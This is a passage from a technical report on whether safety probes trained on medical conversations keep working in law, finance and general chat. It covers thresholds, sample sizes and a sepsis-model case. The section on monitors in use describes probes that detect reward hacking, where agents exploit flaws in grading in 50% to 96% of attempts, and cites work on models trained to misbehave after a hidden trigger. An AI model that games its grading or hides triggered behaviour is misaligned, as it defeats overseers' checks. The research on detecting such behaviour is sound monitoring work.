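Tsatsos tested this by training probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applying each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. The base model's developer had trained one successor to follow instructions and chat. DeepSeek had trained the other, a "distilled" model, on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The angles in the table show how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned in each successor.

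| Base model | AUROC on base model | On distilled successor | On chat successor | Angle, distilled / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° / 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° / 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° / 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° / 17.1° |

The largest loss was 0.011. On his second set of prompts, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053. These losses are much smaller than most losses from changing the dataset or the task.

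If a 30° turn were the only change and the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the transferred probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the gap between safe and unsafe prompts. If a probe trained directly on the successor had an AUROC of 0.93, a 13% smaller gap would lower it only to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the gap, more than expected from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn is at right angles to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect the score.

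Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, including one for whether a prompt begins with "How". The change in the safety direction therefore seems to be part of a general shift in the model's activations.

Tsatsos tested moves from a base model to its successors, but not from one successor to another. A hospital using the distilled Llama model and a firm using the chat version would need the second kind of transfer. As a rough estimate, suppose the two successors moved away from the base model in unrelated directions. The cosine between their safety directions would then be

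cos 35.1° × cos 24.2° ≈ 0.75

A probe trained on the chat model had an AUROC of 0.948. If the hospital's probe kept 75% of that probe's gap, its AUROC on the chat model would be about 0.89. The loss could be smaller, since the losses predicted from the angles were too large for the distilled models. The hospital could also avoid the extra step by running its labelled cases through the base model and training the probe there. Tsatsos tested this kind of transfer.

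The threshold may be less stable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Medical and legal conversations contain many alarming but legitimate questions, such as what dose of a drug is fatal, so a firm will probably need to adjust the threshold after changing models.

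None of the successors came from further training on medical records or legal documents, and such training may change the relevant activations more than general chat training does. The results also apply only within a model family. Tsatsos cites work from Anthropic on models trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger, in which directions for detecting the misbehaviour worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. In many cases a probe can't even be tried on another model because it has the wrong number of weights. For example, an activation has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

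SAEs trained on one model can also work on another, though less predictably. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Kissane and others in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the loss on the chat version, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. For a small Gemma model, an SAE trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. A later study found that features often remained relevant after chat training but fired in different patterns, so their labels might need checking again.

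### What a monitor in use can reveal

Besides the probes that Google runs on Gemini, companies are developing monitors for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its task is graded. Goodfire sells tools for working with AI models, so it has a commercial interest in such monitors being useful.

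Researchers tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. They located a direction for this behaviour by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later.

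These passages suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, although the misleading "living room" label is a reason to be cautious about naming a direction from its strongest examples. Goodfire also reports that the probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to Tsatsos, the accompanying paper shows that the probes transfer to new test environments when the model stays the same.

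This offers some support for the idea that signals about a model's behaviour transfer more easily than signals about a text's topic. It doesn't directly support the hospital's monitor, because a triage assistant that overlooks an emergency isn't gaming anything. The published results also don't divide cases by profession, so a law firm could not look up how Google's or Goodfire's monitor performs on legal advice. Google reports error rates by type of cybersecurity prompt, and Goodfire reports hacking rates by model and benchmark.

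The firm could run a monitor on its own traffic to estimate the false positive rate. Suppose the monitor reads 10,000 messages in a month and flags 70, and reviewers find that 7 of those contain real hazards and 63 are false alarms. Because hazards are rare, nearly all of the 10,000 messages must be harmless, so the false positive rate is about 63 in 10,000, or 0.6%. The firm can calculate this without knowing how many hazards the monitor missed.

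Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has read the 9,930 messages that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and find no hazards, a standard 95% confidence bound still allows for nearly 100 hazards among the rest, so recall could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Reading 3,000 messages without finding a hazard would lower that bound to about eight, but recall could still be below 50%.

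The tests by Kramár and colleagues have a similar limit, because their estimates of missed attacks are only as realistic as the attack examples they used. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts, but the long attack inputs and the attack conversations were synthetic. The researchers measured false alarms on 33,132 short harmless prompts, drawn partly from real traffic.

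Adding a second monitor doesn't fully solve the problem. In Google's combined system, the language model checks only the cases the probe scores in the uncertain range. If a medical probe gives a message about a neglected filing deadline a very low score because it contains no medical vocabulary, the message never reaches the language model. The firm might then discover the miss only when the client loses her claim. It might find such cases earlier if it also sent the language model a small random sample of low-scoring messages.

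## Detecting domain shift when labels are scarce

A law firm that wants to try the hospital's monitor will usually have thousands of legal messages before a lawyer has labelled any. It can still run several checks. Some run automatically on unlabelled messages, and the most useful one needs a lawyer to read perhaps 20. These checks can show that legal text differs from medical text, or that the false positive rate has changed, but they can't measure recall.

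### How far the activations have moved

The firm can start by measuring how different legal activations are from medical ones. A standard measure is the proxy distance, which *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes. An engineer mixes activations from both domains, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell medical from legal, and measures its error rate ε on the rest. The distance is

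2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that only guesses has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error rate of 0.02 gives 1.92, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2. Researchers use this distance as a stand-in for the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound because the exact divergence is hard to compute even for linear classifiers, as *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) notes.

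*The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that the distance scale has no natural cut-off between similar and dissimilar data. A classifier that receives thousands of numbers per message will probably separate medical from legal text almost perfectly, so a distance of 1.92 would be unsurprising. The firm could compare it with the distance between two kinds of medical text on which the monitor already works. If those are also 1.9 apart, the legal figure is no reason to reject the monitor. The firm should also compare messages of similar length and layout, or the classifier may only be detecting differences in format.

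The proxy distance describes a whole collection of messages. To measure how unusual a single message is, engineers can use the Mahalanobis distance:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the message's activation, μ is the average activation in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. A difference from the average counts for more in directions where the training activations varied little. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter for software built on language models. The filter calculates the distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a cut-off.

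A firm could send unfamiliar messages to a person instead of relying on the monitor's score, although at first this might mean sending nearly all of them. The calculation also needs many training messages. If there are fewer messages than entries in an activation, Σ has no inverse and the formula doesn't work without some simplification. Basu and colleagues' 400 triage messages would be far too few.

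Distance can also detect failures on its own. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) fits a monitor to an agent's successful runs and scores each new run by its most unusual step, so it needs no examples of failure. A law firm could try this with files it knows its assistant handled well. However, the paper acknowledges that distance is a usable signal because of the mix of failures in its benchmark. A message that overlooks a filing deadline may look ordinary, in which case the monitor could miss it.

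*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found a similar limit. It plotted the activations of a model trained to judge safety, and familiar data lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance worked best on datasets that were clearly separate from the familiar data in the plot.

### Whether the movement changes the score

A large distance between two domains' activations doesn't necessarily harm a probe, because movement at right angles to its weights w doesn't change the score. If the average activation moves by Δ between medicine and law, the average score changes by w·Δ.

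In this example, the monitor from earlier has a threshold of 1.65 and a 5% false positive rate in medicine, its activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and w has length 1. The table compares a large movement that doesn't affect the score with a small one that does.

| Movement of harmless activations | Proxy distance | False positive rate in law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units at right angles to the weights | 1.99 | 5% |
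| 1 unit along the weights | 0.77 | 26% |

If the firm relied on the proxy distance alone, it would worry about the harmless shift and overlook the one that produces five times as many false alarms. It should therefore also compare the monitor's scores in the two domains.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses scores in this way to check probes after a change to the underlying model. It estimates the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores on harmless prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the threshold is t, the estimate is

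1 − Φ((t − m) ÷ s)

If harmless legal messages have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a threshold of 1.65 gives a false positive rate of about 17%. The firm can roughly estimate the mean and standard deviation from ordinary traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless. A few hundred messages are enough, but the calculated false positive rate will be too low if extreme scores are more common than a bell curve implies.

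The firm may need to repeat the check if it takes on a new kind of work. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes running statistical tests continuously on a safety classifier's outputs, with alarm levels set to limit false warnings.

However, a probe's scores can stay the same even when it has become worse at detecting hazards. In the two-coordinate example where vocabulary carries no information about legal hazards, harmless legal messages score exactly like harmless medical ones. Hazards are rare, so the overall mean and spread would barely change, and the firm would see no sign that the probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.94 to 0.62.

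### Checking the features

If a monitor is built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an engineer can compare explained variance on medical and legal text and also count how often each feature in the monitor fires. A feature that fired on 3% of medical messages and never fires on legal ones can't flag anything in legal text. But a feature that rarely or never fires may still be working correctly. A feature for sepsis should stop firing in a law firm, and a feature for overlooked dangers might rarely fire because such dangers are rare.

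Rescoring the feature labels on legal text can help explain the silence. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model use each label to predict which medical passages would activate the feature, and a firm could repeat the test with legal passages. If the predictions for a feature labelled "urgent deadline" have low precision, the feature often stays silent on passages about urgent deadlines, so the monitor will miss hazards. If they have low recall, the feature fires on passages unrelated to urgent deadlines, so the monitor will raise false alarms.

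Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, made checks of this kind part of a five-stage method for analysing features:

1. State in advance what would count as detecting the concept.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Test whether changing them alters the model's output.
4. Test them again on different kinds of text.
5. Measure how they perform as monitors.

Munigety tried the method on GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, using a single task. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each of 16 names, a small SAE trained on such sentences had at least one feature that fired strongly when that person was the recipient.

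Ten of these features, used as monitors, each had an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC stayed at 1.00 when Munigety introduced new places and objects, and when it reworded the sentence. Yet the false positive rate, averaged over five features, rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects and to 4% with the rewording. The perfect AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because the negative examples didn't contain the name, so a simple search for it would have scored 1.00 too.

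After rewording, the features still fired almost as strongly, but removing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by less than half as much as before. A firm that wants to correct answers as well as flag them would need to test the features for each use.

A test with eight new names came closest to a move from medicine to law, because it changed what the features had to detect. None of the ten chosen features was the most active for any new name. The most active were three other features, including one that covered Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The SAE evidently had more general features that the search on the original names missed, much as Heindrich and colleagues' search on SQuAD missed features that worked on the celebrity questions. Munigety doesn't report an AUROC for the new names.

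### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a monitor's accuracy in a new domain. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced one, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose the monitor misjudges 8% of labelled medical cases. The engineer finds the confidence level below which 8% of medical cases fall, then measures what share of legal cases fall below the same level. If 20% do, the estimated error rate in law is 20%. On image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

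Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. A small example shows why. Suppose 10% of medical messages are hazardous, and the monitor flags 90% of the hazards and 10% of the harmless messages. It therefore flags 18% of messages, half of them correctly. In law, it flags 34%. Two explanations fit this number equally well:

| What stays the same in law | Share of hazards | Monitor's error |
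|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags 90% of hazards and 10% of harmless messages | 30% | 10% |
| Half of flagged messages are hazardous, and about 1% of the others | 18% | 18% |

Only labels can show which explanation is right.

Confidence can also mislead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* cites a case in which a small drift in a safety classifier's inputs ruined its accuracy while its confidence stayed high. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested probes that predict whether a model's reasoning has reached a correct answer. The probes' rankings and confidence scores remained reliable when transferred between two mathematics datasets. Their confidence scores were less reliable on a harder mathematics dataset, and the probes didn't transfer consistently from logic to mathematics.

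Accuracy is a poor measure of a hazard monitor. If 1% of legal messages are hazardous, a monitor that never raises a flag is 99% accurate, so even a correct estimate of its accuracy would not show that it misses every hazard.

A different method uses agreement between classifiers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on original and altered datasets, mostly of images. On many of them, a network's accuracy on the new data followed from its accuracy on the old data by a simple rule:

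Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the bell-curve function used earlier. The share of cases on which two networks agreed followed the same kind of rule, with nearly the same a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can estimate a and b from agreement and then use them to predict accuracy in the new domain. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, 96% accuracy in medicine would become about 89% in law.

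Where the rule held, the estimates had an average error of 2% or less. The method also provides a warning, because when accuracy didn't follow a line, agreement didn't either. This happened with images of cancer tissue, so a shift within medicine can break the rule.

Baek and colleagues found that a and b matched only for neural networks. For linear classifiers, which include linear probes, agreement gave the wrong line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) had partial success with the method in what may be its closest test on activation probes. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of CLIP, a model that processes images, and tried to predict their accuracy on corrupted pictures. The estimates were off by 14.6% on average when the probes started from different random weights, and by 36% to 37% when the probes differed only in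 the order or selection of their training examples.

Probes trained on the same activations tend to make the same mistakes, so they continue to agree when they are wrong. Starting each probe from different random weights reduces this problem, but it may not help with a typical medical probe. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point unless it stops early. If the medical probes all rely on clinical vocabulary, they may all judge a neglected filing deadline to be harmless.

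### Learning from earlier failures

Engineers could also predict failures from what happened to other monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this for changes to a model. He tested probes for four risks in two small models, leaving the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did little harm, but after fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the tests showed an AUROC loss of at least 0.05. Privacy probes degraded the most.

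Duan then trained a predictor on facts available before each update, such as the type of update and how far apart the two classes lay in the original activations. It ranked the losses with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past losses. He recommends using it to decide which monitors to test first, not to certify that one still works. To build a similar predictor for changes of subject, researchers would need many examples of monitors that have already been moved between labelled domains.

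Duan's repair method runs the same unlabelled text through the old and new models, then learns a formula that converts the new model's activations into the old model's. It fixed all 111 failures that needed repair. A firm that moves a monitor from medicine to law can't pair activations this way, because a patient's message has no legal counterpart with the same meaning.

The average performance drop in past domain shifts also doesn't reliably predict the drop in the next one. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), researchers trained probes for the intent behind prompts on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the omitted datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The standard deviation of accuracy at a fixed threshold was 0.25 to 0.30 across the omitted datasets, compared with about 0.01 when the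 training and test data came from the same datasets.

Part of that variation probably comes from the threshold. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contained both harmful and harmless prompts. The other 22 contained only one kind, so accuracy on them is either recall or the share of harmless prompts passed, and a change in the scores can push either measure close to 0 or 1.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, the firm can choose a new threshold using its own harmless messages. To get a 1% rate, it can score 1,000 of them and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. This threshold is imprecise because it depends on only about ten messages. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the true rate, assuming the messages are independent.

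| Harmless messages | Number above the threshold | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03%–5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5%–1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8%–1.2% |

With 1,000 messages, a firm that expects 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless messages could get between about 50 and 180. The range is wider if many of the messages come from the same few clients.

Hazards hidden among the supposedly harmless messages cause a different error. For the monitor whose scores average 3 for hazards and 0 for harmless messages, setting the threshold at a 1% false positive rate on a clean sample gives a recall of 75%. If the firm instead uses raw traffic in which 1% of messages are hazardous, many of the highest scores belong to real hazards, so the threshold ends up too high and recall falls to about 63%.

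A lawyer can avoid this without reading all 1,000 messages. She can start with the highest score and work down until she has found ten harmless messages, since messages below that point don't affect the threshold. In this example she would read about 17 messages, and the seven or so hazards among them would be the firm's first labelled cases.

A few unusual harmless messages can still make the threshold for flagging much too strict. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, one monitor occasionally rated safe examples as very unsafe. To avoid flagging them, the researchers had to choose a threshold that missed most problems in many test sets.

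The firm also has to decide whether to count alarms per message or per conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a high AUROC doesn't by itself support a claim about alarms, and that researchers should check which unit an alarm refers to. If the messages' scores are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per message could mean that 18% of harmless 20-message conversations raise at least one alarm.

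Resetting the threshold restores the false alarm rate but not lost recall. At a 1% false positive rate, the two-coordinate probe catches 46% of hazards in medicine but 3% in law, where vocabulary is uninformative. The firm would still see exactly as many false alarms as it had planned for. On very long inputs, the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested also raised few false alarms but missed nearly every attack.

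Recall at a low false positive rate can fall much more than AUROC does. In Duan's tests, probes for high-stakes conversations lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC after an update, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 0.117. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless cases, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

To find out whether recall has collapsed, the firm could have a lawyer write 20 messages that contain legal hazards and see how many the monitor flags. If it flags none, its recall on messages like these is almost certainly below 14%. If it flags all 20, recall on such messages is probably above 86%, but real clients may describe their problems less clearly than the lawyer did.

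## A study that would answer the question

Twenty test messages can show that a monitor's recall has dropped sharply in law, but not why, or whether the monitor would do better in finance. To find out, researchers would have to test one medical monitor, unchanged, on law, finance and general conversation. None of the experiments described so far did this. Hospitals have had a similar problem with a simpler kind of monitor, and their experience shows what such a study has to control for.

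### How a sepsis model fared in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Like the triage probe of Basu and colleagues, it was a logistic regression, but its inputs were entries in the patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication, rather than activations. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

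Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests with a total cohort of 922,754 and reports an AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at its standard alert thresholds, caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

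The mix of patients was part of the problem. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in sicker patients.

Epic and its critics also disagreed about what the model should predict. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

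The model may also have used a shortcut. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the model may have been detecting their suspicions.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, but the same score meant different things at different systems.

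| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. This is a large difference for a model that predicts one disease in one country and that every site had already fine-tuned on its own past patients. Moving a threshold from a hospital to a law firm is a much bigger change of setting than moving it between hospitals.

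### One monitor in twelve settings

The study would use one model and one probe. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a reasonable choice because Basu and colleagues have already shown that a probe can find medical hazards in its activations. The researchers would train the probe only on medical advice requests, use only medical data to choose its layer and set its threshold at a 1% false positive rate, and change nothing afterwards.

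They would then test it in four domains (medicine, law, finance and general conversation), each in three formats. In an advice request, the user describes a situation in a paragraph. In a document review, the same facts appear somewhere in a long document, such as a discharge summary or a lease. In a long dialogue, they emerge over about 20 messages. A professional would write each situation in all three formats, as Li and colleagues did when they rewrote medical advice as code, so that the content stays the same when the format changes. Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix can't separate the effects of content and format because each of its domains came with its own task.

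The main measure would be the transfer loss: the AUROC of a probe trained in that setting minus the AUROC of the medical probe on the same cases. These invented results show how the design separates subject from format:

| Transfer loss | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 0 | 0.04 |
| Document review | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A study that compared only medical advice with legal documents would find a loss of 0.16 and might blame it on the law. The full table attributes 0.04 to the subject and 0.12 to the format. If the loss on legal documents were 0.30 instead, neither change alone would account for it. The extra loss from combining them would be

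loss(law, documents) − loss(law, advice) − loss(medicine, documents)

or 0.30 − 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.14.

The probe should read the model's answer, averaging the activations over its tokens. Activations on the user's message can't show whether the model will overlook something in its answer, because it hasn't written the answer yet. Averaging over the answer alone also keeps a long contract from dominating the average. In a long dialogue, the probe would score each answer, and the highest score would be used for the whole conversation.

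### Defining the same harm in every domain

The dispute over sepsis shows why researchers should settle the definition before testing. One definition works in all four domains: the user faces serious, avoidable harm that the answer does not address.

Each part needs a rule that labellers can apply. Harm could count as serious if it involves death, lasting injury, permanent loss of a legal right or loss of more than three months' income. It is avoidable if the user can still prevent it. An answer addresses the harm if it names the danger or recommends a step that would prevent it.

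| Domain | What the user writes | What the answer does | Who labels the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks which painkiller is safe for a bad headache and mentions seeing flashing lights | Recommends acetaminophen but not an urgent check for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy | Physicians |
| Law | A woman wants help with a letter to the insurer of a driver who injured her almost three years ago, in a state where such claims expire after three | Drafts the letter without mentioning the deadline | Lawyers who practise in that state |
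| Finance | A man asks how to raise his transfer limit so he can move his savings to a "safe account" that a caller from his bank told him about | Explains how to raise the limit without warning him about a common fraud | Bank fraud investigators |
| General conversation | A tenant asks how to silence a carbon monoxide alarm that keeps going off at night | Explains how to remove the battery | Trained lay readers, who can consult a specialist |

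The examples from medicine and general conversation both involve bodily harm. If every general case involved bodily harm, a monitor that detects only bodily danger would seem to work in general conversation. The general cases should therefore include other harms, such as posting a photograph of a passport online, and the researchers should report results for bodily and other harms separately.

Three people would independently label each case, recording separately whether the harm is serious, whether the user can still avoid it and whether the answer addresses it. About half the harmless cases would contain a real danger that the answer does address. A monitor that only detects serious conversations would flag these too, which would lower its score. The other half would be near copies of the hazardous cases with one fact changed, such as an accident that happened one year ago instead of almost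 three.

The researchers should also report how often the labellers agree. If lawyers disagree with one another more than physicians do, any monitor will tend to score lower in law, even one trained on legal data.

Labellers must not see the monitor's scores, and users must not see its flags during the test. Wong and colleagues had to study a sepsis model that was already sending alerts to doctors. They warn that the alerts may have led doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures. Their definition of sepsis depends on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

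Finally, the model should write its own answers, since a monitor trained on errors that people invented may fail on the model's own. Collecting enough of the model's errors takes many hazardous messages. With the refined scoring, the triage model missed 39 of 144 hazards, or 27%. At that rate, the study would need about 550 hazardous messages to collect 150 misses. With a stronger model that missed 5%, it would need 3,000.

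### What to compare the monitor with

The medical probe's scores mean little without other detectors tested on the same cases.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A probe trained in the target setting | That the medical probe scores badly only because the cases are hard |
| A probe trained on every domain except the target | That no shared direction exists, when medical data alone simply failed to reveal it |
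| A text-only baseline trained on the same medical cases | That the probe is an expensive keyword filter |
| A language model that reads the conversation and the definition of harm | That the firm would be better off without a probe |
| A probe trained on all three medical formats | That a loss comes from the subject, when more varied medical data would have prevented it |

The text-only baseline is the comparison most likely to expose a shortcut like the one in the sepsis model.

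Every probe should train on the same number of cases. Otherwise, a large medical dataset could make the medical probe look better than a local one. With 300 cases in each domain, researchers could train a local probe on 240, test it on the other 60 and rotate until they have tested all 300. The medical probe would train on 240 medical cases. The probe trained on every domain except the target would use 80 cases from each of the other three.

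As with the questions about company filings, all versions of a situation have to go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the transfer loss will look too large.

The language model would cost more to run than a probe, so the researchers should report its cost alongside its accuracy. They could also apply the label-free checks to each setting before scoring the labelled cases. With twelve settings, they could begin to see whether any of those checks predicts the transfer loss.

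### How many cases it would take

Medical researchers have often used a rule of thumb to decide how many new patients they need to test a model. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients who have the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point. They advise choosing a margin of error for each measure, then calculating how many cases that requires.

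The sample size a study needs can vary a lot between measures. Riley and colleagues calculated how many patients they would need to test a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Estimating its AUROC to within about 0.05 required 347 patients, but properly checking whether its predicted risks were too extreme or too cautious required 949.

For a rate such as recall, the number of cases needed is roughly

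n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If the monitor's recall is about 90% and the researchers want to know it to within 5 percentage points, they need

3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

real hazards. If 1% of conversations contain one, they would have to label about 13,800 unselected conversations to find that many. To measure a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 points, they need

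3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,500

harmless conversations, which the same 13,800 would easily supply.

Repeating this in all twelve settings would mean labelling 165,600 conversations. If three people labelled each conversation and spent five minutes each, the labelling would take about 41,400 hours, or more than 20 person-years of full-time work by doctors, lawyers and other specialists.

Measuring recall and false alarms on separate data takes much less work. For recall and AUROC, each setting would have 150 missed hazards and 150 harmless cases, all prepared in advance. One professional would screen the model's answers for suitable cases, and three would then label them. At five minutes per reading, the whole study would take roughly 1,500 hours, including the medical training cases.

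To measure the false positive rate, the researchers would run the monitor on 9,500 real conversations in each setting and read only the ones it flags, which would be about 95 if the threshold still flagged 1% of conversations. A firm with only 2,400 conversations could still measure the rate to within 0.4 percentage points.

Legal and medical conversations are confidential, but researchers may not need to collect them in one place. Wong and colleagues analysed the data at each health system separately and pooled only the results. Similarly, a law firm could run the monitor on its own computers and report only the counts.

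Prepared cases may be easier than real ones, so the study should also check recall on real conversations in at least one legal setting. The researchers could read every conversation flagged by any of their detectors, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the detectors together flag 690 of 13,800 conversations, 130 of these contain missed hazards, and the medical monitor caught 117 of them. If a random 1,000 of the remaining conversations contain none, the unread conversations could still contain up to about 36 hazards, so the monitor's recall would be between about 70% and 90%. Reading 4,000 without finding a hazard would narrow the range to between about 85% and 90%, and the researchers would still have read only about a third of the 13,800 conversations.

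The 300 prepared cases also limit how precisely the study can measure transfer losses. An AUROC near 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 0.04, and so would the difference in AUROC between two probes whose errors are moderately correlated. The extra loss from changing subject and format together combines three such differences, which raises its margin to about 0.06. The study would probably detect the extra loss of 0.14 in the earlier example but could easily miss one of 0.05.

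### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

If researchers choose a standard after seeing the results, they can describe almost any loss as acceptable. They should therefore publish the standard first. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of hazards in medicine, and the lawyers involved decide that they could accept no less than 80% in law. With 150 legal hazards, the possible verdicts are:

| Hazards caught | Verdict |
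|---|---|
| 130 or more | Recall is very probably above 80%, so the monitor passes |
| 110 to 129 | The study can't tell |
| 109 or fewer | Recall is very probably below 80%, so the monitor fails |

A monitor that caught 125 of 150, or 83%, would not pass, because its true recall could still be below the 80% minimum. The standard also needs a limit on false alarms, such as 2%, or a monitor could pass by flagging everything.

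Nine of the twelve settings are outside medicine. If the monitor's true recall were exactly 80% in each, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would pass by luck. The researchers should name in advance the settings that matter most, perhaps advice requests in law, finance and general conversation, and treat a surprising pass elsewhere as a reason for another test.

They also have to state whether an alarm counts once per conversation or once per answer. When Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, the new sepsis model at Michigan caught 60% of cases, and 13% of its alarms were correct. When they counted every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the same model at the same threshold caught 25%, and 2% of its alarms were correct.

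The researchers would first measure recall in each setting with the original threshold. They would then reset the threshold using harmless conversations from that setting and measure recall again. Together with the comparisons, this second measurement would help them identify why a monitor failed and what the firm could do about it.

| Result in law | Likely explanation | What the firm could do |
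|---|---|---|
| The medical probe meets the standard with its original threshold | The monitor transfers in full | Use it, and keep checking a sample |
| It meets the standard only after the threshold is reset | The ranking transfers, but the scores have shifted | Reset the threshold before use |
| It fails, but the probe trained on all other domains works | A shared direction exists, and medical data alone didn't isolate it | Ask for a monitor trained on several domains |
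| Both fail, but the local probe works | Legal hazards need their own direction | Label legal cases |
| Even the local probe fails | The activations may not carry the information in a form this type of probe can use | Use a language model that reads the text |
| The text-only baseline does as well as the medical probe | Wording is enough to identify the hazards | Use the cheaper text filter |
| The medical probe works on advice requests but not on documents | The format causes the failure | Train on medical documents too, and test again |

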